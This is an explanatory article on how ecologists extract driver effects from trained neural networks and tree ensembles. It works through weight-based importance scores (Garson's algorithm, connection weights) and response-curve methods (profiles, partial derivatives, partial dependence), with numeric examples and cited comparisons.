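# Interpreting machine learning models in ecology: can a neural network reveal how drivers affect a response?

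## What ecologists ask of a fitted model

Ecologists use machine learning to predict quantities such as the number of species at a site, the chance that a particular species lives there, or the growth of a tree. The inputs are environmental measurements such as temperature, rainfall, soil, and how often a place burns. Ecologists call an environmental variable that they think influences the outcome a driver, and they call the outcome the response. Neural networks and tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) often predict a response well, but finding out what they have learned about each driver takes separate work.

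Suppose an ecologist has counted plant species on several hundred plots and trained a model on those counts, using each plot's climate, soil and fire history. The model accurately predicts species richness, the number of species, on plots kept out of the training data. She now wants to know how temperature affects richness. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2021) use a similar case in *Study becomes insight* to argue that an accurate model may still give little insight. They hope machine learning can help answer three questions: which drivers influence the response most, what shape each driver's effect takes, and how drivers interact, meaning how the effect of one depends on the level of another.

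Which drivers matter most and how each one affects the response are separate questions. The second covers the direction and shape of the effect and how it depends on other drivers. A ranking of drivers by importance can put temperature first without showing whether warmth raises or lowers species richness. A curve of average richness against temperature can hide a rise on wet sites and a fall on dry ones.

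The same questions come up with species distribution models, which predict where a species occurs from environmental variables. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) write that these models are meant both to predict well and to give insight into what drives the distribution, and that the growing complexity of neural-network versions has made the insight harder to extract. An agency that wants to know where to survey for a rare plant may need only the map, but a manager deciding whether to reduce the frequency of burns in a reserve needs to know how burn frequency affects the species.

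### From inputs to a prediction

Linear regression is the natural benchmark. It predicts the response as ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, where the x's are the drivers and the b's are coefficients estimated from data. If the response is the number of species and the coefficient for temperature is 2, each extra degree adds two species to the prediction on every plot, regardless of rainfall.

The neural network that ecologists took up in the 1990s has one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Lek and Guegan (1999), in *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction*, set out its arithmetic. Each hidden unit j multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through the sigmoid function f(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the values coming from the hidden units.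 The whole model is one formula:

ŷ = f( u₀ + Σⱼ uⱼ · f( wⱼ₀ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ ) )

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and uⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The thresholds wⱼ₀ and u₀ are weights on an input that always equals 1. Since ŷ lies between 0 and 1, an analyst predicting richness first rescales the counts to that range.

Training starts from small random weights. For each plot, the algorithm computes a prediction ŷ, compares it with the observed value y, and calculates an error term δ = (y − ŷ) f′(a), where a is the summed input to the output unit and f′(a) is the slope of the sigmoid at that point. It changes each output weight by δ times the value of the hidden unit feeding that weight, multiplied by a small learning rate. It then passes the error back through the output weights to the hidden units and corrects the input weights in the same way. This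 procedure, called backpropagation, repeats until the error is small enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function, so the ecologist does not have to decide beforehand whether richness rises, saturates or peaks. Deep networks have many hidden layers.

A decision tree sorts plots into groups. It might first separate plots warmer than 12 °C from cooler ones, then divide the warm plots by rainfall and the cool ones by soil type, and so on. Its prediction for a new plot is the average richness of the training plots in the same group. A small tree is easy to read, but a single tree tends to predict poorly. A random forest therefore grows many trees, each from a random resample of the data, and lets each split choose from only a random subset of the inputs. The forest averages the predictions of all its trees, and because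 the trees differ, their errors partly cancel.

Boosted regression trees also combine many trees, but grow them in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by earlier trees, and the prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs, each scaled by a learning rate (0.01 in the models of Yu and colleagues). Pichler and Hartig (2023) write in *Machine learning and deep learning*, a review for ecologists, that combining simple models often lowers prediction error but makes the result harder to interpret.

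### Why there is no coefficient to read off

The closest thing a network has to a regression coefficient is the slope of its prediction with respect to one driver. Differentiating the formula gives

∂ŷ/∂xᵢ = f′(a) · Σⱼ uⱼ · f′(aⱼ) · wⱼᵢ

where aⱼ is the sum arriving at hidden unit j. Both a and aⱼ depend on all the inputs. The slope for temperature is therefore a different number on every plot, and it changes when rainfall changes even if temperature does not.

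In a made-up network that predicts richness, temperature x runs from 0 at the coldest site to 1 at the hottest, and two hidden units compute f(10x − 3) and f(10x − 7). The output unit weights them by 4 and −4, with a threshold of −2. Predicted richness is then 14% of its maximum at the coldest sites, 74% in the middle and 14% again at the hottest. Both weights on temperature are +10, but raising temperature lowers the prediction over the upper half of its range. If rainfall is added to the unit f(10x − 7) with a negative weight, predicted richness starts to fall at a higher temperature on wet sites than on dry ones. The same sums produce both the curve and the interaction, and no single number in the network represents either.

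A tree ensemble's prediction stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. What the model has learned about temperature is spread across hundreds or thousands of splits, each of which applies only to the plots that reach it.

A regression coefficient also comes with a confidence interval and a p-value, both of which depend on an assumed probability model of how the data arose. Machine learning algorithms instead minimise a general measure of error without assuming such a model, and Pichler and Hartig note that they usually give neither simple effect estimates nor measures of certainty. Refitting the model on many resamples of the data can provide confidence intervals, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model.

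A coefficient can be easy to read and still describe nature poorly. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on the hump above would have a slope of zero, and the ecologist would conclude that temperature does not matter. Linear regression is easy to read because it allows only one shape. Shi, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning and its applications in ecology*, use the term white boxes for models that can be understood from their structure alone, such as a linear regression or a single decision tree. Black boxes such as random forests need additional tools to interpret. Most of these are post hoc methods, which are applied after training to describe what the model has learned.

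### Where the "black box" complaint came from

Lek and Guegan trace the first uses of neural networks in ecology to the start of the 1990s. In 1991 Colasanti pointed out similarities between networks and ecosystems and recommended networks to modellers. Within a few years ecologists were using them to predict trout numbers, phytoplankton production and fish diversity, and most of these early studies found that networks outperformed classical methods. In December 1998 about a hundred people from 24 countries met in Toulouse for the first workshop on neural networks in ecology. In their introduction to its proceedings, Lek and Guegan call the network a "black box" approach, but hardly as a criticism, as they praise its predictive capacity in the same sentence.

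The people building the models already recognised this difficulty. Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996), in *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, predicted the density of brown trout in 232 short stretches of 13 Pyrenean streams. They used a network with eight hidden units and eight input variables, including elevation, depth, water velocity and shelter. The model fit closely, with an R² of 0.879 (1 would be perfect). But a network of that size has 81 weights, counting thresholds, and the researchers conceded that it does not make clear what each variable contributes. To find out, they fed the trained network invented combinations of inputs and plotted how its prediction changed. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, report that neural networks had been labelled a "black box"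 because people believed they offered little explanatory insight, a belief that can be tested.

Since then machine learning has become ordinary in ecology. Pichler and Hartig's analysis of the literature shows boosted trees becoming more common in the mid-2010s, followed by deep neural networks. *The first systematic map of evidence syntheses* (Poo Hernandez, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found 72 systematic reviews and similar syntheses on artificial intelligence in ecology, the earliest from 2017 and 27 of them from 2025 alone. Random forests appear in 55 of the 72, boosted trees in 17, and convolutional networks, which are designed for images, in 57. These counts of reviews measure how much attention the methods receive rather than how often they are used. More of the reviews cover image data (59) than numeric data (40). Much of the image work identifies species in photographs or classifies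 land cover, where estimating the effect of a driver is rarely the goal. Only three of the reviews explicitly compared the new methods with conventional statistical or ecological models.

Where drivers do matter, ecologists still complain that machine learning models are hard to interpret. *Algorithms going wild* (Cipriano, Noce and colleagues, 2025), a review of 326 papers centred on terrestrial ecology, lists the complexity of the algorithms and the difficulty of interpreting them among the obstacles to wider adoption, along with poor data and heavy computing demands.

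### Three meanings of "revealing a relationship"

Ecologists may want to learn quite different things from a fitted model, and the trout network is a good example for distinguishing them. When Lek and colleagues varied elevation, predicted density was highest between 600 and 1,000 metres. It fell steeply up to 1,300 metres and then stayed level up to 1,900.

In the narrowest reading, the curve describes the function that the network has learned. With the other inputs set to chosen values, the network's output falls as elevation rises from 1,000 to 1,300 metres. Anyone who has the network can confirm this by computing the output, and it would be true even if the network were a poor model of trout. Lek and colleagues recognised that some of their invented combinations of inputs might match no real stream. For those combinations, the curve shows only what the formula produces in the absence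 of data.

Ecologists can make a bolder claim by reading the curve as a description of the association in the data. For example, they might conclude that, among streams like these, sites at 1,300 metres hold fewer trout than otherwise similar sites at 1,000 metres. This conclusion requires the network to have learned a real pattern rather than chance patterns in one sample.

Collinearity, meaning correlation between inputs, makes it hard to tell which input affects the response. Suppose two inputs, A and B, always take the same value. Then 2A, 2B and A + B give identical predictions, so comparing their accuracy cannot show which formula is right. Only data from sites where A and B differ can separate their effects, and if such sites are few, the answer depends on a handful of observations. In the Pyrenees, winter and summer temperatures are so strongly related that either could explain the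 link between temperature and trout, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge. A random forest tends to divide importance between two such inputs, because when one is unavailable at a split, the forest will often use the other. Pichler and Hartig add that when collinearity is severe, removing a driver that affects the response can improve the predictions. Penalties that shrink a model's weights towards zero also do not reliably keep the causal driver of a correlated pair, although some were invented to cope with collinearity.

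The most ambitious way to read a fitted model is as a causal claim about what would happen to the trout if someone, or a changing climate, altered the driver. Nobody can alter a stream's elevation, which stands in for temperature, slope and water chemistry. Lek and colleagues also suggest that gorges, common in that part of the Pyrenees between 900 and 1,300 metres, may sharpen the decline in trout by blocking their movement. If cold causes the decline, a warmer climate should bring more trout to those elevations, but warming alone would do little if the gorges are responsible. The fitted curve is the same in both cases. A confounder, a variable that influences both the driver and the response, can mislead in a similar way.

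Yu and colleagues reason that since machine learning often predicts better than traditional regression, the fitted models must capture the underlying relationships. This argument is reasonable for associations but does not extend to causes, because a model can predict well using a variable that is only correlated with the real driver. Pichler and Hartig therefore warn against treating the output of explanation tools as estimates of causal effects.

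It is easy to confuse a driver's effect on a model's predictions with its effect on a species, particularly now that the tools run at great scale. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Reveals Spatially Divergent Effects of Global Change on Mammals*, a preprint, covers 1,992 land mammals and 16 environmental drivers. It relies on Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among its inputs. These values describe how the distribution models use each driver. Calling them effects of global change on mammals, as the title does, also requires assuming that the models learned the associations correctly and that those associations are causal.

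## Reading a neural network's weights

A network's weights and thresholds determine every prediction it makes, so they must also contain whatever it has learned about each driver. In the 1990s and early 2000s, ecologists took up several methods meant to extract this information directly from the weights. After training, these methods need only a few multiplications and additions to produce a number for each driver.

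A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it predicts species richness, on an arbitrary scale, from temperature x₁ and rainfall x₂. The analyst has standardised both inputs, so that 0 is the average site and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Two hidden units, A and B, apply the sigmoid function f and have no thresholds. The output unit adds up their weighted values without a sigmoid of its own:

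ŷ = 1 · f(2x₁ + x₂) + 2 · f(−x₁ + x₂)

Temperature has a weight of 2 into A and −1 into B. Rainfall has a weight of 1 into each, and the output weights are 1 for A and 2 for B.

Standardising the drivers matters for any method that compares weights, because otherwise a driver could look important merely because of its units. For example, recording temperature in tenths of a degree makes its values ten times larger, so temperature weights a tenth the size give the same predictions.

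### Drawing the network

In 1999 Özesmi and Özesmi published a model of where marsh birds nest, along with a way of drawing a network that they called a neural interpretation diagram. Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan explain how to make one in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*. Each weight is a line between two units, thicker for larger weights, black for positive and grey for negative.

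To read the diagram, the analyst follows a path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. If both lines on the path have the same colour, raising the input raises the prediction along that path, and if the colours differ, raising the input lowers it. In the small network, a thick black line connects temperature to A, and a thinner black line connects A to the output. The line from temperature to B is grey, and the line from B to the output is thick and black. Raising temperature therefore raises predicted richness through A and lowers it through B. The diagram cannot show which effect is larger at a given site, because that depends on where each hidden unit sits on its S-shaped curve.

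Interactions are harder to spot. Because the sigmoid is curved, when a hidden unit receives two inputs, the effect of one on the unit's value depends on the other, whatever the signs of their weights. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, propose that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs, but this rule misses many interactions. For example, unit A has two positive weights, yet raising temperature from 0 to 1 increases its value by 0.38 at average rainfall and by only 0.22 when rainfall is 1.

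Large networks also make these diagrams hard to interpret. The diagram of the Pyrenean trout network would have 72 lines even without the thresholds. Özesmi and colleagues consider diagrams with 20 or more variables too complicated to give any insight. Marcus Beck, whose R package draws these diagrams, called them "quite useless for anything but the simplest models" in *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on the blog R is my friend.

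### Garson's algorithm

Garson proposed in 1991 to replace the picture with one percentage per input. With wⱼᵢ and uⱼ again standing for the weights into and out of hidden unit j, the importance of input i in a network with H hidden units is

Gᵢ = (1/H) · Σⱼ ( |wⱼᵢ uⱼ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ uⱼ| )

For each hidden unit, the calculation multiplies each incoming weight by the unit's output weight, drops the signs, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. An input's importance is the average of its shares over all the hidden units.

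In the small network, the products through A are 2 for temperature and 1 for rainfall, so temperature's share is 2/3. Through B they are −2 and 2, which become 2 and 2 without their signs, so temperature's share is 1/2. Averaging the shares across A and B gives temperature 58% and rainfall 42%.

In this form of the formula, the output weight uⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows this simplification explicitly. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the prediction therefore counts as much as one that dominates it. Another version of the algorithm avoids this by multiplying each unit's shares by the size of its output weight before adding them up. For temperature, that gives (2/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) / 3, or 56%, leaving 44% for rainfall. Both versions are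 called Garson's algorithm, so a published percentage is hard to interpret unless the study includes its formula.

Özesmi and colleagues describe a cruder measure they call relevance, which is the sum of an input's squared weights divided by the sum of the squared weights for all inputs. Temperature's relevance is (4 + 1) / 7, or 71%.

Because it drops the signs, the percentage does not distinguish a driver that raises richness from one that lowers it. It also adds opposing effects as if they reinforced each other, so an input whose paths cancel out can rank near the top. Kingston and colleagues consider such scores misleading for that reason.

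### Adding up signed products

The connection-weight method keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights along each path and adds up the products:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ uⱼ

Rainfall gets 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and temperature gets 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. By this measure, temperature, which Garson's algorithm ranks first, has no importance.

If the hidden units passed on their inputs unchanged instead of applying a sigmoid, the network would be a linear regression and the sum Cᵢ would be the coefficient of input i. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* uses this equivalence to treat connection weights as the counterpart of regression coefficients. With sigmoids, the connection weight leaves out the slope of each hidden unit's curve, which changes from site to site. At the average site in the small network, both hidden units are at the middle of their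 curves, where the sigmoid's slope is 1/4. The prediction's slopes there are 0 for temperature and 0.75 for rainfall, a quarter of the connection weights, but this relationship does not hold at other sites.

Computing the predictions themselves shows how much it misses:

| Rainfall | Temperature −1 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wet) | 2.03 | 2.19 | 1.95 |
| 0 (average) | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
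| −1 (dry) | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On wet sites, predicted richness peaks at average temperature. On sites with average rainfall, it declines slowly as temperature rises, and on dry sites it dips in the middle of the temperature range. Temperature's importance scores, 58% from Garson's algorithm and 0 from the connection weights, don't show these patterns. An ecologist who trusted the connection weights would drop temperature from the discussion, while one who trusted Garson's algorithm would call it the main driver without being able to say how it affects richness. Rainfall has the stronger effect over this range, since every column changes by about 1 or more from dry to wet, so the connection weights give the better ranking.

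The connection weight is exactly zero because of the weights chosen for the example, but some cancellation occurs in any network that produces a hump. One part of the network must raise the prediction and another must lower it, so their products have opposite signs. The humped network described earlier also has a connection weight of zero, even though temperature is its only input.

### Testing weights against chance

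Neither score has a natural yardstick. Garson's percentages add up to 100 even in a network trained on random numbers. Connection weights have no fixed scale, and Beck, in *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, the manual of his R package, advises against comparing them between models. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, proposed a randomisation test to separate weights that reflect a pattern from those that could have arisen by chance. It works as follows:

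1. Train the network on the real data and record the product of weights along every path, along with the total for each input.
2. Shuffle the observed responses among the sites, which destroys any link between drivers and response.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record the same quantities.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times, to see how large each quantity gets when there is nothing to learn.
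5. Compare the real values with this range. If an input's value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as significant at the 95% level.

The analyst can then delete the connections that fail and redraw the diagram with fewer lines.

Kingston and colleagues tried a variant on a time series they had generated. Each value was 0.3 times the previous one, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise. They gave the network five hidden units and the last 15 values as inputs, then repeatedly tested, pruned and retrained it. After seven rounds with backpropagation, only the three correct inputs remained. Their connection weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57, close to the true coefficients. A training method that searches from many starting points at once reached the same three inputs in four rounds.

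That is a good result, but the case was easy. The series is linear, and the pruning correctly removed every hidden unit, leaving a network whose connection weights are little more than regression coefficients. In the small richness network, the test would probably reject temperature even though it produces the hump, because its total of 0 lies in the middle of any range produced by shuffling. The separate products, 2 and −2, might pass, which is a reason to test individual paths as well as totals.

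Shuffling the response also removes the effects of all the drivers at once. The test therefore checks whether a weight is larger than it would be if no driver mattered, so a variable that merely correlates with a real driver can easily pass.

### Two comparisons that disagreed

By the early 2000s, ecologists had several ways to rank a network's inputs but little evidence for choosing among them. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek's *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* applied seven of them to the same problem, predicting the density of brown trout redds (nests dug in gravel) from habitat characteristics. One method was a form of Garson's algorithm. Two others produced response curves, either from the slope of the output (partial derivatives) or by varying one input while holding the rest fixed (Lek's profile method). A fourth added noise to an input and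 measured the change in the output. The remaining three were stepwise methods, which track how the error changes as inputs are added, removed or fixed at their means.

Gevrey and colleagues found partial derivatives the most useful because they gave the most complete results, and ranked the profile method second. Garson's algorithm and the noise method ordered the inputs well but were unstable. Classical stepwise selection came last.

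Olden and colleagues replied in 2004 that the trout data could not show which method was accurate, since nobody knows how important each habitat variable is to trout. They simulated data from relationships they had defined, so they knew the correct ranking, and measured how closely each method reproduced it. Connection weights reached an average similarity of 0.92 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, then the most common in ecology, scored lowest. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the other methods identified the first few or none.

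The studies contradict each other less than their rankings suggest. Connection weights ranked first in the 2004 study but were not tested in the 2003 one. De Oña and Garrido (2014) recount in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* that Olden and colleagues ran the same seven methods and added connection weights as an eighth. The two teams also used different criteria. Gevrey and colleagues valued a method that described how the output changes along each driver, which partial derivatives do and a single number cannot. Olden and colleagues scored only the order of the inputs. Their evidence on that narrower question is much better because they knew the correct order and could compare the results with it.

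Their result is less certain to hold for hump-shaped responses and interactions. Connection weights work well when a driver pushes the response in one direction throughout, because the products then mostly share a sign. Other researchers' successful tests used responses of this kind. Kingston and colleagues used a linear series. In a 2013 blog post, Beck trained a network with eight hidden units on 10,000 simulated observations of a response that was a linear function of eight correlated inputs. His version of Garson's algorithm, modified to keep the signs, closely matched the true coefficients, and he suggested trying quadratic terms and interactions next. *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015), published later in the same journal as both comparisons, argues that most such comparisons share characteristic shortcomings.

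### Different weights, same predictions

Many sets of weights produce identical predictions. All these methods assume that something definite about what a network does can be inferred from its weights, so their assumption is only partly true.

A network's predictions stay the same if two hidden units are swapped along with all their connections. They also stay the same if the sign of every weight into a hidden unit and of its output weight is reversed, provided the output threshold is adjusted to compensate, because f(−a) = 1 − f(a). A network with eight hidden units therefore has 8! × 2⁸ (about ten million) equivalent arrangements of this sort. These changes can make the diagram look quite different, with black lines turning grey and units changing places. Garson's percentages and the connection weights stay the same, since both depend only on products summed over all the hidden units.

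Other changes do affect the scores. Suppose unit A in the small network splits into two identical copies, each with half the output weight. The predictions and the connection-weight scores stay the same, but the usual version of Garson's algorithm now counts A's shares twice, which raises temperature's score from 58% to 61%.

Connection weights have their own weakness where the sigmoid flattens out. Suppose a dataset has no sites between 11 and 13 °C, and a hidden unit switches from 0 to 1 at 12 °C. Whether the unit's temperature weight is 10 or 100 per degree, its value at every site is the same to within 0.0001. Temperature's connection weight through that unit is ten times larger in the second network, but the data provide no basis for choosing between the two.

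Something like this may have happened in another experiment by Kingston and colleagues. They compared the pruned network for their time series with an earlier one that still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. The typical errors were almost the same, 0.544 and 0.542, and the plotted predictions nearly overlapped. In the larger network, however, the largest connection weights, both about 3.5, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which play no part in the series. The largest weight for a correct input was −1.3. Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that its good fit had hidden this. But if those two inputs had affected the predictions as much as their weights suggest, the two networks' predictions could hardly have been so similar. The hidden units may have been working on the flat part of their curves, in which case the weights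 exaggerated the error. The weights alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What changes when the network is retrained

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data generally end with different weights. De Oña and Garrido measured how much this affects importance scores, using a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada who had rated the service on 12 aspects such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. They trained networks with 1 to 30 hidden units, 50 times for each size, and kept the size with the lowest average error, which was six units. The 50 networks of that size differed only in their starting weights.

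Most of the trained networks predicted overall satisfaction with an error below 5%, but their importance scores varied widely. With connection weights or partial derivatives, almost any aspect of the service could score anywhere from 0% to 100% of the maximum importance, depending on the run. Lek's profile method and the noise method gave steadier scores for some variables. The profile method, for example, always scored frequency above 70%. With every method they applied, however, de Oña and Garrido found the ranking from any single network too unpredictable to use.

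Averaging each score over the 50 networks helped a great deal. All four methods then ranked frequency, speed and information highest, in that order, and mostly agreed on the least important aspects. The percentages still differed. Cleanliness scored 3% with the profile method, 27% with connection weights and 44% with partial derivatives, so the averages support a ranking better than they support claims about how much more one variable matters than another. Averaging also cannot recover an effect that cancels out within every network. If all 50 had learned a symmetric hump, their average connection weight would still be close to zero.

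Newer and larger networks have the same problem. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* describes retraining P-NET, a deep network whose structure follows biological knowledge, 50 times with different random starting weights. Importance scores can differ between copies trained this way even when their accuracy is similar. When inputs are collinear, as they often are in ecology, the starting weights can determine which ones a network relies on.

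Özesmi and colleagues trained every network they tried from at least five random starts, mainly to judge its accuracy fairly. One of their models scored 0.746 on its training data, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.663 when estimated by resampling the same data, and to 0.511 on an independent data set. The model's weights would have described patterns that did not exist outside the training data, even if they had looked sensible in a diagram.

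### Deep networks

With a single hidden layer, the number of paths from an input to the output equals the number of hidden units. Each further layer multiplies that number by its own number of units. In a network with three hidden layers of 50 units, each input has 125,000 paths to the output, too many to draw.

Garson's algorithm was designed for one hidden layer, and Beck's package applies it only to such networks. Some studies have extended it, including *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, a medical paper that adapted it to two hidden layers. The connection weights method generalises more easily. The analyst multiplies all the weights along each path and adds up the products, and Beck's package does this for any number of layers. But in a deeper network, the sum leaves out the curved response of every unit on every path, and positive and negative products have many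 more chances to cancel.

Methods for deep networks therefore usually combine the weights with the values that pass through the network for a particular case. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes several. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts from the prediction and works back towards the inputs, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions to its sum. Because the method uses the values from each case, its results can differ between a wet site and a dry one, whereas the connection weights are the same for both. However, it explains one prediction at a time, so an overall ranking of the inputs requires combining many cases.

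### Who still uses these methods

Weight-based methods remain in use, often in fields far from ecology. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) applied both Garson's algorithm and connection weights to forecasts of radon in an underground laboratory. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) used Garson's algorithm more than twenty years after Olden and colleagues ranked it last. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology* (2026) used connection weights and an interpretation diagram. These ranked the duration of ultrasound treatment first for oil yield and its power a close second, which agreed with the significance tests of a conventional regression model fitted alongside the network.

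Software helps keep these methods in use. Beck's package has ready-made functions for the diagram, Garson's algorithm and connection weights. RDocumentation's *NeuralNetTools* page (2022) lists 4,867 downloads a month, although the latest version dates from January 2022. Ecologists who have moved to random forests or boosted regression trees cannot use any of the three methods, because those models have no connection weights.

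## Drawing response curves from a trained model

Ecologists can also learn what a model does without reading its weights, by changing one input and recording how the prediction changes. Most methods of this kind work with tree ensembles as well as neural networks, and they produce a curve rather than a single score. They differ mainly in how they treat the other inputs, which can greatly change the curve when drivers are correlated.

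Suppose a model predicts species richness, as a share of its maximum, from temperature x₁ and rainfall x₂, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model is f = x₁x₂, so high richness requires both warmth and rain. For simplicity, assume the data come from a region where x₂ equals x₁ at every site and the sites are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The region then has no warm, dry sites or cold, wet ones. A site with a temperature of 0.8, for example, has a rainfall of 0.8 and a predicted richness of 0.64.

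### Lek's profile method

Lek and colleagues drew their trout curves with a procedure that now carries Lek's name. For each driver, it works as follows:

1. Choose 12 evenly spaced values between the driver's minimum and maximum in the data.
2. Set every other input to its own minimum and compute the prediction at each of the 12 values.
3. Repeat this with the other inputs all at their first quartile, then their median, third quartile and maximum.
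4. At each of the 12 values, plot the median of the five predictions.

The profile is L(x) = median of f(x, Q_q) over q = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where Q_q is the set of other inputs, each fixed at its own quantile q.

In the richness example, the five rainfall levels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At a temperature of 0.8, the predictions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their median, 0.4, is the profile's value at that temperature, and the whole curve is 0.5x₁. The five lines fan out from zero, which shows that temperature matters more where there is more rain, but taking the median discards this information. The version in Beck's R package keeps the lines separate and by default draws one for each of six quantile levels, according to its documentation, *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network*.

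In the trout profiles, predicted density rose with the area of shelter until shelter covered about 2% of the stream, then levelled off, which agreed with an earlier statistical analysis of Pyrenean trout. Predicted density fell with increasing Froude number (a measure of how fast the water flows for its depth) and barely changed with depth.

In *Predicting the abundance of minnow Phoxinus phoxinus (Cyprinidae) in the River Ariège*, Mastrorillo, Lek and Dauba (1997) applied the same method to a network with five hidden units. They had caught fish and recorded ten habitat variables at 465 points in a French river. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.946, compared with 0.218 for a linear regression on the same variables. In its profiles, minnow abundance rose with gravel and sand and fell with pebbles, water velocity and distance from the bank. It peaked at intermediate levels of boulders,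 mud, cover and depth, and hardly changed with marl.

The curve for distance from the bank falls, which is surprising because the raw correlation between distance and abundance was weakly positive, at 0.197. The network may have separated the effect of distance from that of other variables that change across the river. But the fall may also come from combinations of inputs that were absent from the training data, and the profile alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

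The method routinely produces such combinations. The percentages of boulders, pebbles, gravel, sand, mud and marl describe the same riverbed, so they should add up to about 100. Their total is too low when all are set to their minimum and too high when all are set to their maximum. The trout profiles have a similar flaw because the Froude number is calculated from velocity and depth. In a real stream, depth cannot change while velocity and the Froude number both stay fixed. The flat curve for depth is therefore weak evidence that depth does not matter to trout.

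Beck's package can partly address this problem by sorting the sites into clusters with similar conditions and holding the other inputs at each cluster's average, instead of setting them all high or all low together. The other inputs then form a plausible combination, but it may still be unrealistic when the driver being varied takes extreme values.

### Partial derivatives

The chain rule gives the exact slope of a network's prediction with respect to one driver, ∂f/∂xᵢ, at every site in the data. For a network with several hidden layers, this means multiplying the weights and the slopes of the hidden units layer by layer. The R package *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) does this and summarises the slopes by their mean and standard deviation across the sites. The mean slope is one form of average conditional effect, a counterpart to the regression coefficient. Plotting the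 slopes against the driver gives more detail. For a hump-shaped response, the slopes are positive below the optimum and negative above it.

In the richness example, the slope for temperature is ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂, which is rainfall. Since rainfall equals temperature at every site, the slope is 0.8 at a site with a temperature of 0.8. Across all sites, the slope has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

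Pizarroso and colleagues tried the method on simulated data in which the response was X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise, and a third input had no effect. The slopes had these means and standard deviations:

| Input | True effect | Mean slope | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | curved, X₁² | −0.005 | 1.945 |
| X₂ | straight, −0.5X₂ | −0.486 | 0.067 |
| X₃ | none | −0.003 | 0.030 |

The standard deviation is essential here because X₁ and X₃ both have a mean slope close to zero. Pizarroso and colleagues interpret a large standard deviation as a sign of a non-linear relationship, but an interaction can also make the standard deviation large. In the richness example, the response to temperature is a straight line at any fixed rainfall, but its slope varies between sites because their rainfall differs.

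The method uses only conditions that occur in the data, which is its main advantage over the profile. But a slope describes only the effect of very small changes in an input. If predicted richness drops sharply at 12 °C and no site lies close to that temperature, the slope at every site can be zero even though the prediction differs greatly between cool and warm sites. For the same reason, the method is useless for tree ensembles, whose predictions change only in jumps. Analysts also need to put the inputs on a common scale before comparing their slopes.

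Pizarroso and colleagues state that the slopes will be the same for any network that predicts accurately enough. They trained 50 networks of each of three sizes on the simulated data, and with enough hidden units the results hardly varied. But the simulated inputs were random numbers with no built-in correlation. The claim fails when inputs are collinear. In the richness example, x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂² give identical predictions at every site, but their slopes for temperature at 0.8 are 0.8, 1.6 and 0. This may partly explain why de Oña and Garrido found such unstable scores in their survey of bus passengers.

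### Partial dependence

Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001, and Yu and colleagues call them a mainstay of ecological inference. One early application in ecology, mentioned by Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, used boosted trees to study how the environment influences the distribution of a freshwater eel. To find the partial dependence at a temperature of 0.8, the analyst sets temperature to 0.8 at every site, leaves each site's other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this over a range of temperatures gives the curve. For n sites the formula is

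PD(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

where cᵢ stands for all the other inputs at site i. In the richness example cᵢ is just the site's rainfall, which averages 0.5. The partial dependence is therefore 0.5x₁, or 0.40 at a temperature of 0.8.

Lek's profile gives the same line here, but the two methods generally differ. Partial dependence takes the other inputs from real sites, so in the minnow study the riverbed's mix of gravel, sand and mud would always be possible as long as the driver being varied is not one of the three.

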